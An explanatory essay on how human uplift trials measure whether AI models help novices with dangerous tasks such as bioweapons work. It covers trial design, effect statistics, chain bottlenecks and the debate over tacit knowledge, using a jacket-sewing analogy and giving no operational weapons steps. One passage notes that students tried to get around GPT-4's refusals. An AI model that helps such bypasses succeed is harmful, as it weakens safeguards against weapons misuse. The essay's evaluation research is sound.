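# What limits novices in dangerous tasks, and how uplift trials could measure it

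## What an uplift trial measures and what counts as a bottleneck

A human uplift trial is an experiment that tests whether access to an AI model helps people do a task better than they could without it. The models are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In AI safety, the concern is that these models could help novices, who have little or no training in the field, do dangerous tasks, mainly making biological weapons and breaking into computer systems. Few people can do these things today, so the number of possible attackers would grow if a chatbot enabled many more to do them. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they set proxy tasks, which are safer but require similar skills.

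An uplift trial measures how much a model helps, but not why novices fail, which is harder to establish. A person who cannot finish a laboratory procedure may lack a fact that a chatbot could supply or a skill that text cannot convey.

### A two-arm trial

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps beginners sew a lined jacket. They recruit 200 adults who have never made a garment and randomly assign each to one of two groups, called arms. People in the control arm may search the web, watch videos and read manuals. People in the AI arm may do all of that and also use the chatbot. Everyone gets the same cloth, the same sewing machine and the same four weeks. At the end, a tailor who does not know which arm made which jacket marks each one as wearable or not. The share of people who produce a wearable jacket is the endpoint, the outcome by which the researchers judge the trial.

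The researchers assign people at random because, if people chose for themselves, the keener ones might pick the chatbot and sew better anyway. The researchers also count everyone they assigned, including people who drop out and people in the AI arm who never open the chatbot, so the result is the effect of having access, and the effect of heavy use could be larger or smaller. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised trials with at least two arms, and the median study had 110 participants.

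Suppose 13 of 100 people in the control arm finish a wearable jacket, and 26 of 100 in the AI arm do. The difference is 13 percentage points, and the risk ratio, which is the success rate in the AI arm divided by the success rate in the control arm, is 2. A rise from 1% to 2% has the same risk ratio but adds only one success per hundred people, while a rise from 60% to 73% adds 13 successes per hundred with a risk ratio of only about 1.2. Estimating how many additional people would succeed requires the difference and a guess at how many would try.

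Many papers report an odds ratio instead, which tends to make the effect look larger. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases, and half of the students used a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for the others. That is a difference of 45 points and a risk ratio of 2.4, but the adjusted odds ratio was 7.0, because odds compare successes with failures (about 3.4 to 1 with the model and 0.5 to 1 without it). It does not mean that students with the model were right seven times as often, since seven times 32.4% is more than 100%.

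Ratios also break down when nobody in the control arm succeeds, because the divisor is zero. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the resulting infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has made an impossible task possible. That interpretation is reliable only if the control arm is large. If the true success rate without the model is 1%, a control arm of 100 people will still have no successes in more than a third of trials.

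### What researchers mean by "uplift"

Uplift most commonly means the change in what people can do when they have an AI model, compared with people who don't. The word suggests a gain, but some studies find none, so Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a trial by their organisation, the AI evaluator METR, found in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced software developers 20% slower. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for such studies, avoids the label "uplift" in favour of "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero.

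The same guidelines list definitions of uplift that contradict one another. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any increase in human performance that comes from AI access as uplift. The British government's AI institute has tied uplift studies to bad actors and real-world harm. OpenAI has used "uplift" to mean improvements from one model version to the next, with no human user in the comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues define "harmful capability uplift" as what a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond search engines, public documents and ordinary software. Under that definition, the control group must have those tools, or the trial will overstate the uplift.

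Some recent uplift studies have no control arm in this sense. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had a model, either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and spent eight hours making a piece of software run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. An "uplift of 1.8" can therefore mean that 1.8 times as many people succeed, or that the same people work 1.8 times as fast as they would with an older model. These results mean very different things for dangerous tasks, because a speed-up among people who could already do the job doesn't increase the number of potential attackers.

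Uplift can occur without learning, and an attacker who can use the model throughout a task does not need to learn. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a trial with 573 participants in which consultants used ChatGPT for data science tasks outside their training. They scored higher on the tasks than the control group, but afterwards, without ChatGPT, they were no better at answering technical questions.

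### Why written tests are not enough

Models already beat experts on many written tests of dangerous knowledge. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, states in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and have since exceeded it by up to 60%. They did up to 90% better than human experts at giving advice about failed laboratory experiments. The institute adds that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support PhD researchers give. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the group that ran the largest public laboratory trial so far, compares a high test score to memorising a driver's manual.

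Companies and governments want trials because their decisions depend on what people can do with a model. In 2025, as Vaccaro and colleagues note, OpenAI promised to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic promised to identify whether its models "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. "Counterfactual" here means compared with what the person could have done anyway, a comparison that tests of the model alone don't include.

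A harmless trial shows how much a model's performance alone can differ from that of people using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name the likely conditions and decide where to seek care. Some used one of three older language models, and the control arm used whatever they would use at home. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases, apparently in part because people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of the necessary details. Participants then failed to pick out the good suggestions, and fewer than 34.5% of their final answers contained a relevant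 condition, a worse result than the control arm's. The models' scores on exam questions did not predict how well people would do with their help. For some scenarios, a model scored above 80% on matching questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology problems done at a computer. Even so, the models often did better alone than novices did with them, which suggests that users did not get the best help the models could give (weak elicitation). Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition, in which the model does the task alone, so that researchers can see how much people add or lose. This works for written tasks but not for physical ones such as sewing a jacket, which a chatbot cannot do.

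### The arithmetic of a chain

Most dangerous tasks, like most crafts, consist of steps that a person must complete in order. A step's success rate is the share of people who pass it among those who reach it, and the chance of finishing the task is the product of these rates. Suppose the jacket has four steps, and beginners without a chatbot pass them at rates of 90%, 80%, 30% and 60%. Their chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6, or about 13%.

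| Step | Step success rate | People past this step, out of 100 who start | Finishing rate if this step alone rose to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the cloth | 90% | 90 | 14% |
| Joining the body | 80% | 72 | 16% |
| Setting the sleeves | 30% | 22 | 43% |
| Fitting the lining | 60% | 13 | 22% |

Raising one step's success rate multiplies the finishing rate by the step's new rate divided by its old one. If a chatbot made everyone succeed at joining the body, that step's rate would go from 80% to 100% and the finishing rate from 13% to 16%. If the chatbot instead raised the sleeve step from 30% to 60%, the finishing rate would double to 26%. Even a 20-point improvement on the sleeve step, the same as for the body, would raise the finishing rate to 22%. The weakest step has the most room for gain. It also limits the finishing rate, because if only 30% of people can set a sleeve, at most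 30% can finish, however well they do the other steps.

A bottleneck is the step or skill whose improvement would most raise the chance of finishing the whole task. In this example, it is the sleeves. A chatbot may not help with that step. If it made the first two steps certain to succeed but didn't help with the others, the finishing rate would rise to 18%, a risk ratio of 1.4, and the sleeves would still be the bottleneck.

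These forecasts assume that the later rates stay the same when an earlier one changes, but often they will not. Without the chatbot, about 22 people in a hundred reach the lining, all of whom could set a sleeve unaided. With the chatbot, 43 reach it, and the additional 22 or so are people who would otherwise have dropped out. If only 40% of these weaker sewers can fit a lining, the finishing rate is 22% instead of 26%. The success rate at the lining step falls from 60% to 50%, although nobody has become worse at linings. A researcher who compared the arms at that step alone might conclude that the chatbot did harm. Random assignment makes the arms alike at the start, but only comparisons that count everyone who started preserve that similarity. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the paper on Active Site's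 trial, that results for single tasks are harder to interpret because participants had to pass some tasks before they could try others.

A step's success rate also depends on correctly counting who reached the step. In the AI arm of the same trial, 56 people had apparently prepared correctly for one piece of bench work, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 21%. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 had started with a plan that could have worked. Counting only those 29 raises the rate to 41% and attributes some of the failures to the models' advice instead of the novices' bench skills.

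### When the last step hides the rest

In a harder version of the jacket task, the first three success rates stay the same, but only 5% of those who reach the last step, fitting the lining, can do it. The chatbot again doubles the success rate for sleeves, from 30% to 60%. Out of 100 people in each arm, about 43 with the chatbot and 22 without it reach the last step, a gap that chance would rarely produce. About two people finish in the AI arm and one in the control arm. With numbers that small, the AI arm would finish no more jackets than the control arm in over a third of such trials, and a researcher who looked only at finished jackets would usually report no clear effect.

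A floor effect occurs when so few people succeed in either arm that a trial cannot reliably detect a real difference. Hong and colleagues, for example, planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the control arm would complete the core laboratory sequence, but only 6.6% did. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Recording how far each person gets recovers some of the information the endpoint misses, though completing early steps is less useful to an attacker who cannot complete the last one.

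### Four candidate bottlenecks

Researchers disagree about which part of a dangerous task is the bottleneck for novices. One view is that novices mainly lack information and would get much further if someone told them what to do. Another is that they lack hands-on skill and tacit knowledge, which is know-how that nobody has written down or could easily write down. A third is that things go wrong for everyone, but novices fail at error recovery, which means noticing a fault, finding its cause and correcting it. A fourth is that the hardest part is integration, which means choosing, ordering and joining steps so that together they achieve the goal.

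A beginner making a jacket can fail in each of these ways. One has never read that a sleeve is cut slightly larger than its armhole. Another has read it but still puckers the cloth. A third sees that the jacket hangs badly but cannot tell whether the cutting or the sleeve is the cause. A fourth can do every step but attaches the lining too early.

The design of a trial can remove a bottleneck by accident. A written test leaves out hands-on skill, and a single short attempt gives participants no chance to recover from an error. Organisers who divide the work into separate tasks have already done much of the integration themselves, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their participants never had to join the steps into one workflow. If the model helps mainly with the part that the organisers took out, the trial will miss that benefit, and the result will look the same as if the model were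 useless. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore ask researchers to state how they expect the model to help before they collect data, because a null result is otherwise uninterpretable. To do this, researchers need to know where the difficulty lies. One candidate method for finding out is cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation techniques that identify the cues, decisions and knowledge behind skilled work.

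## The view that novices mainly lack information

If novices fail because they don't know what to do, a chatbot is close to an ideal remedy. It can draw on more text than any expert has read, and it will explain a point as often as the user asks. People who hold this view think experts could put most of what a novice needs into words, and that a model can find those words and adapt them to the user. Harvard's Belfer Center considers this kind of help the most immediate misuse risk from AI in biology. It warns that models can help users search the literature, work through protocols and "substitute for previously tacit knowledge", which lowers the "informational barriers" that once slowed novices.

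Much of the information is already on the web, so the view depends on novices being unable to find or understand it there. Some people struggled with this in the trial of biology problems by Zhang and colleagues. One person in the control arm complained that the available sources were "far too complex for me to understand", and another watched a whole video course to grasp a single algorithm. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) adds that models could pass on small adjustments to laboratory procedures that people could describe but seldom write down. A model might also make a project look more achievable, so that more people try it and more succeed, even if the success rate stays the same.

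### Putting know-how into words

Brent and McKelvey make the fullest argument for this view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, December 2025). They argue that safety assessments underestimate the danger, partly because assessors assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay on their paper, they count knowledge as tacit only if people can't easily articulate it, so it stops being tacit once someone has expressed it. They then split tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and consider whether a model could give guidance on each. For example, a tailor's feel for cloth might include choosing a fabric that keeps its shape, knowing how closely to pin a seam and sensing how hard to pull. A chatbot could explain the first two and give at least rough advice about the third.

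Brent and McKelvey's main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011 with no formal scientific training, having learned mostly from online sources. They judge that his chemistry was more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses. They derive "elements of success" from this case and from earlier efforts to document technical work in biology. These elements are parts of a technical project that a language model can describe in words, and they include acquiring materials and carrying out technical procedures.

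The example supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. It shows that one determined person could do without formal training, but not how many others tried and failed. He also succeeded years before chatbots existed, so the web alone gave him enough information. If his case is typical, a lack of information does not stop most people, and a better source of it would add little. He also needed more than written instructions. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* describes how he chose among alternatives to suit his circumstances and repeatedly had to work out what had gone wrong. This fits the view that error recovery is the bottleneck at least as well as it fits the view that information is.

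The method also favours the conclusion, because searching a bomber's notes and other documents for the elements of success will find only what people write down. The resulting list can show that much of the work can be described, but not that the list includes everything important. Describing a skill also doesn't always teach it. A recipe can accurately tell a cook to fold in the egg whites until the mixture is just combined, but a beginner may still ruin several cakes before learning what that looks like.

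An experiment on a harmless task gives better evidence that models can put unspoken know-how into words. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o conversations in which children made maths mistakes, along with a novice tutor's and an expert's reply to each mistake. The model then wrote out the steps that the experts seemed to follow. The researchers recruited 500 people who had never tutored maths, analysed replies from 456, and compared several kinds of guidance. People who read the steps that the model drew from the conversations scored closer to the experts than those who read a guide that earlier researchers had built from interviews with expert tutors.

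The model had apparently conveyed something that the experts could not explain. GPT-4o also scored the replies, though the researchers compared its ratings with those of experienced tutors on 40 conversations. The bigger limitation is that this skill consists of writing a short message, and the model learned it from written messages. There is no comparable written record of how people move their hands at a laboratory bench.

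Brent and McKelvey also criticize benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to score models. They think existing benchmarks miss much of the help models can give to both novices and skilled people. They call for new ones built on the structure of the task, which would check whether a model can guide a user through each element of success. If the task were making a jacket, an ordinary benchmark might include a question about what a dart is for. A task-structure benchmark would cover the model's guidance on buying cloth, cutting it, fitting the pieces and fixing a badly set sleeve. Such a test could show which parts of a task models still explain badly, but it would still grade only the model's answers and wouldn't show what a novice could do with them. In a June 2025 version of the paper, Brent and McKelvey conceded that it might already be too late for better benchmarks to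 make a difference.

Some benchmarks treat tacit knowledge as a kind of information. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". To answer the tacit knowledge questions, outsiders would need to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field. Only people who have tried the procedure know the answers to the troubleshooting questions. Every model that OpenAI tested beat 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. Because the test covers rare facts that a model can state in a sentence, a high score is weak evidence about skills that take practice.

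### Early trials of written answers

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to see what non-experts could do with a chatbot. In a class at MIT, three groups of three or four non-scientists spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. People with graduate training in science did not take part. Soice and colleagues concluded from the groups' reports that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, "even to people with little or no laboratory training".

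The exercise cannot support such a strong conclusion. It had no control arm, so nobody knows how far the students would have got in the same hour without a chatbot. They could also use search engines on their own devices, and they had heard experts discuss the subject beforehand. The students did no laboratory work, which was beyond their skills. Soice and colleagues call it a qualitative exercise and acknowledge that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process. The exercise did show that the chatbots of 2023 would give beginners relevant information, often readily.

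OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a randomized controlled trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Experts marked the answers out of 10 without knowing whether the participant had access to GPT-4.

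With GPT-4, accuracy rose by an average of 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone. With about 25 people in each arm of each group, the trial could detect only very large effects.

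Accuracy improved at almost every stage, and students with GPT-4 reached the experts' baseline at two of them, magnification and formulation. But only a score of 10 meant a fully successful answer, and very few people scored even 9 at any stage after ideation. GPT-4 therefore left a large information gap, even in written answers. The completeness score was meant to measure whether people had included the tacit information they needed for each key step, but OpenAI suspected that it partly measured length, because models write down many details that a person might find but not record.

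The students gained less than the biologists, though they should have gained more if lack of information were the main problem, since they had more to learn. The comparison is imperfect because the biologists used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some time trying to get around its refusals. Another possible explanation is that people need some knowledge to use a model well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers.

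OpenAI's researchers found that dangerous information was easy to obtain without AI and that bioterrorism was historically rare. They concluded that factors other than information, such as access to a laboratory or expertise in the relevant sciences, were "more likely to be the bottleneck". That inference is uncertain, since bioterrorism could be rare because few people want to commit it.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

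Models had improved a great deal by the time Zhang and colleagues ran their study, published in February 2026. The researchers, mostly from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, gave 57 novices eight sets of tasks. Those in the AI arm could use several 2025 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare the models' answers. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a single question to 13 hours for the longest exercise.

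The reported 4.16-fold gain in accuracy is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. This is a large gain, but people with models still got more than four in five answers wrong. Strict marking explains some of the errors, because several task sets required participants to pick every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

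The result also depends largely on ten participants, with backgrounds such as English, psychology and film, who answered all the questions in six of the eight task sets. They worked alternately with and without models, so the researchers could compare each person with themselves, but ten people cannot represent novices in general. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long task in one arm. Some participants in both groups had tested or prompted language models before, which may have made them better than most novices at getting help.

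Novices with models beat experts on three of the four task sets for which the researchers had expert scores. They scored 28% against the experts' 22% on virology troubleshooting, and 41% against 31% on questions about human pathogens. The experts did better on molecular biology, scoring 33% against 25%. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half, so some of the novices' lead may come from the extra time.

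Models working alone scored 49% on the molecular biology questions, nearly twice as much as novices using models. Refusals don't seem to explain the gap, since 90% of participants in the AI arm gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Novices had trouble deciding what to believe. Most tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. When participants said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time in the AI arm and 35% of the time in the control arm.

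People with models clearly beat the best model on only one task set, a general exam called Humanity's Last Exam. A few participants had found some of that exam's questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early. The lack of a clear advantage on the other task sets casts some doubt on the claim that a model can tailor its knowledge to the user. A novice who receives a correct answer still has to recognise it as correct, and may lack the knowledge to do so.

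The longest exercise came closest to a direct test of the information view, by accident, because the organisers gave everyone in both arms the published paper it was based on. The advantage of having a model disappeared. People with models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper meant participants needed to read rather than search, which would mean that models helped in other exercises mainly by finding the right source. However, only about 15 people did this exercise, and the organisers had not given the paper to the models, which may have put the models at a disadvantage.

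Zhang and colleagues also suggest that correcting errors may explain the gains in their study better than gathering information does. They used a language model to classify participants' notes and estimated that having models made the correction of major errors 37 percentage points more common. This estimate is rough, with an interval from 6 to 67 points. They found no clear change in how often people did their own research or explained things for themselves. Participants, however, most often rated explanations of concepts (35%) or retrieval of information (25%) as the models' most useful help, and only 12% chose error detection. If the researchers' explanation is right, even a better score on a written test may not come from filling gaps in knowledge.

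### From knowing to doing

These studies show that models can narrow an information gap, and the newer study shows it much more clearly than the older ones. They don't show that this gap stops people from carrying out a dangerous task, because no participant carried one out. Suppose 40 out of 100 beginners can learn from the web how to do a job, and a chatbot raises that number to 100. If nine in ten of those who know how can do the job, the number who finish rises from 36 to 90. If only one in ten can, it rises from 4 to 10. A written test would give the same results in both cases, and the risk ratio for finishing would be 2.5 in both, but in the second case 90 people would still fail with perfect information.

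The example also shows that information can matter even when it isn't the bottleneck, since an increase from 4 successes to 10 would be alarming if the task were dangerous. But a benchmark doesn't measure that increase, because the share of hard questions that people answer correctly is not the success rate of a step. A person may need only a few of the answers to finish the task, or may need one that no question covers.

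Good instructions don't always improve even a written plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which experts sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as those in an expert's plan, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools in only one of four weapons domains. Physical work may be even harder to improve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* contrasts the 4.16 figure with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which models did not significantly raise how many novices completed the work, and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital tasks. Zhang and colleagues call the transfer from computer to laboratory an "urgent open question".

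*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a widely used test of dangerous knowledge, defends measuring knowledge even though obtaining materials and equipment may be the tighter bottleneck today. It argues that automation and outsourcing could loosen that bottleneck, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around practical obstacles. These are good reasons to track models' knowledge, but they concern what could happen if other barriers fall and don't show what stops novices now. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no detailed theoretical model or empirical analysis of how access to information raises the risk across the whole chain from planning to harm. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that assessments often overestimate explicit knowledge, the opposite of Brent and McKelvey's complaint.

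Cost is one reason so much of the evidence consists of written answers. The AI Security Institute has run several experiments in which people use models for scientific tasks, and finds that they are slow and expensive but give results that are easy to interpret. Question-and-answer tests are easier to run but harder to interpret, and they are becoming less informative. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about models, although the difficult ones still do.

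A trial could test the information view by adding a third arm. In the jacket example, one group would have the web, another the web and a chatbot, and the third the web and a thorough manual written by a tailor. If the manual helped as much as the chatbot, and most people in both groups finished, information was probably what beginners lacked. If the chatbot group did better than the web-only group but the manual group didn't, the benefit probably came from something a fixed text can't offer, such as answers to questions about a particular mistake. If most people in all three groups still failed at the sleeves, the problem would be something other than what they had read.

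## The view that novices mainly lack hands-on and shared know-how

Many sociologists and historians of science think that written instructions, however thorough, leave out much of what makes technical work succeed. People learn the rest by doing the work, often beside someone who has mastered it. If novices mainly lack this hands-on knowledge, a chatbot will help them only a little, because it mostly offers more instructions.

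### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), traces it to a political quarrel. Polanyi opposed plans for the state to direct research, arguing that only scientists could manage science because the knowledge behind it was too personal for any government to possess. The concept helped historians explain why scientists often cannot repeat work from published papers alone. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, could read many papers by its inventor's group at Berkeley, but they often failed until they hired somebody who had worked there.

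The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three classes, which *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) uses to discuss biological weapons. One class, weak tacit knowledge, is know-how that somebody could write down but nobody has, because they can't find the words, don't want to share it or never thought it worth the trouble. For example, a tailor may always wash linen before cutting it, so that the finished jacket won't shrink, but not think to mention this until an apprentice asks. A chatbot could easily pass on such knowledge if anyone has written it down.

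Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that words cannot convey, such as how to ride a bicycle. A book can describe how to balance, but the reader still has to practise. Such skills are not always slow to learn, since many children learn to cycle within a few weeks.

Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group. The members of a string quartet each know their own part, but they keep together through habits formed over years of rehearsal. If the quartet breaks up, no player can take its way of playing to another group. Collins's idea was broader. Taber (2013) explains in *Personal or Collective Knowledge* that Collins located collective knowledge in society as a whole and thought of individuals as drawing on it. Writers on weapons narrowed the idea to teams of experts from different fields. A novice who works alone cannot have a team's knowledge, but may not need it.

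### From nuclear to biological weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, brought the concept of tacit knowledge into the study of weapons. Drawing on designers' recollections and the history of how nuclear weapons spread, they concluded that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing them. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to redo some of the inventing. In an article for The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom did engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

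Dennis describes a case that comes close to an experiment. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, whose designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests failed. Dennis takes this as a sign that they lacked know-how, but acknowledges that they were also trying new designs, which might have failed even with experienced designers.

These histories are better evidence that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a weapons programme than that it prevents one from succeeding. Other countries built nuclear weapons by working out for themselves much of what the first designers had learned. Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer, but will probably not stop.

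Researchers who studied biological weapons were more pessimistic about what written knowledge can achieve. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, technicians and managers. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) concluded from studies of past programmes that even an organisation that gathers the necessary information and expertise may fail.

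*Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, recounts one of these interviews. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, and the scientist immediately replied that it would be easy. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley then asked the scientist to describe the work stage by stage. At each stage the scientist thought of something else the group would need to know, and by the end no longer thought it was so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

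The anecdote suggests that experts forget how much they know, which is a good reason to distrust their first impressions. It is weaker evidence that novices can't do the work, because a long list of things to know doesn't show how long each takes to learn. Explaining every stage of cooking an omelette would also produce a long list, yet most people learn to cook one.

Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of these programmes, argued in *Bioweapons proliferation* that existing ideas of tacit knowledge were too crude to assess how weapons might spread, partly because biological technologies keep advancing and diffusing. Revill and Jefferson (2014) argued in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* that threat assessments often neglect tacit knowledge and so give a distorted picture, but they also found that information technology had partly eroded such knowledge.

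The argument about chatbots repeats an older one about synthetic biology, which aims to make living things easier to engineer. The New Atlantis' *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* describes how some scholars expected "de-skilling", meaning that the techniques would gradually require less know-how until people without training could use them. Sceptics replied that the work still took years of practice. Jefferson and colleagues compared the field to aeronautics, where the use of standard parts doesn't enable a member of the public to build an aeroplane and fly it.

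Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, dispute a background paper for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The paper's writers claimed that the web was helping people transfer tacit knowledge, and that kits let less skilled people do work that once took significant training. Marris and colleagues reply that people can sometimes put weak tacit knowledge into words, but acquire the stronger forms only through trial and error or from a master. The same distinction applies to chatbots, and it limits what the Norwegian bomber's success can show about biology. Marris and colleagues cite a study of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo that concluded that biological weapons need more tacit knowledge than chemical ones. They themselves doubt that any field is free of tacit knowledge, and note Collins's view that people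 need some even to use a bread machine with a manual.

### Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case against "de-skilling"

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies this literature to AI. The central claim is that instructions are incomplete because the people who write them know more than they can express. A novice who follows every line therefore still lacks some of the knowledge that made the procedure work for its writers, who may not know what they left out.

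Instructions also reflect the conditions in which they were written. Another laboratory will have different equipment, water and staff skills, so its workers must experiment to adapt the procedure. A home baker has the same problem on a smaller scale when a recipe from a professional kitchen comes out burnt in an older oven. A chatbot can suggest changes, but it has only the baker's description of the oven, and the baker may not notice which details are worth mentioning.

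The main historical evidence is a Soviet case in which one site had to produce a weapon that another had designed. The staff had extensive written instructions but took five years, partly because they lacked know-how and partly because they had to adapt the process to the new site. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the original site came to work beside them. Adapting the process took three more years of experiments. The case is a strong example against the idea that documents are enough, because the staff were not novices. It also suggests that even with help from experienced colleagues, people still have to adapt a process to a new site.

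Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's third claim is that AI-generated instructions can contain serious errors, and someone without training in the field cannot tell which parts are wrong. An expert could interpret the advice better but would still have to test it in the laboratory. The written studies give this claim some support. Novices in the trial by Scale AI and SecureBio were right less than half the time when they said they were certain, even with several models to compare. But the claim weakens as models improve, because a user who always receives sound advice doesn't need to judge it.

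The article also rejects Brent and McKelvey's narrow definition, in which know-how stops being tacit once someone expresses it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists working side by side can put some tacit knowledge into words, but describes several "reservoirs", each with knowledge that the others lack. Individuals have personal skills, some unconscious, that others acquire only by working alongside them for a long time. Teams have communal knowledge that no member fully possesses and that tends to disappear when the team separates. Organisations have working practices and ways of reasoning that help or hinder learning. Since no individual can hold all of this, giving one person better instructions leaves most of the problem unsolved.

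This argument explains well why established teams can lose an ability when they break up, but not as well how anyone first acquires one. Every team began without communal knowledge, and the designers of the first atomic bombs had no experienced bomb designers to learn from. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that a group could build such knowledge over time, but says the speed depends on the expertise it starts with and on whether its members can work in ways that let them learn. Most secret programmes start with little expertise and organise themselves to avoid detection, which makes learning harder.

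### SecureBio's reply

In October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, replied to this view in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They accept that tacit knowledge exists, but object that the term covers everything from handling a basic laboratory tool to diagnosing a fault that no one has seen before. They argue that people who treat these as one barrier overestimate how hard the easy skills are.

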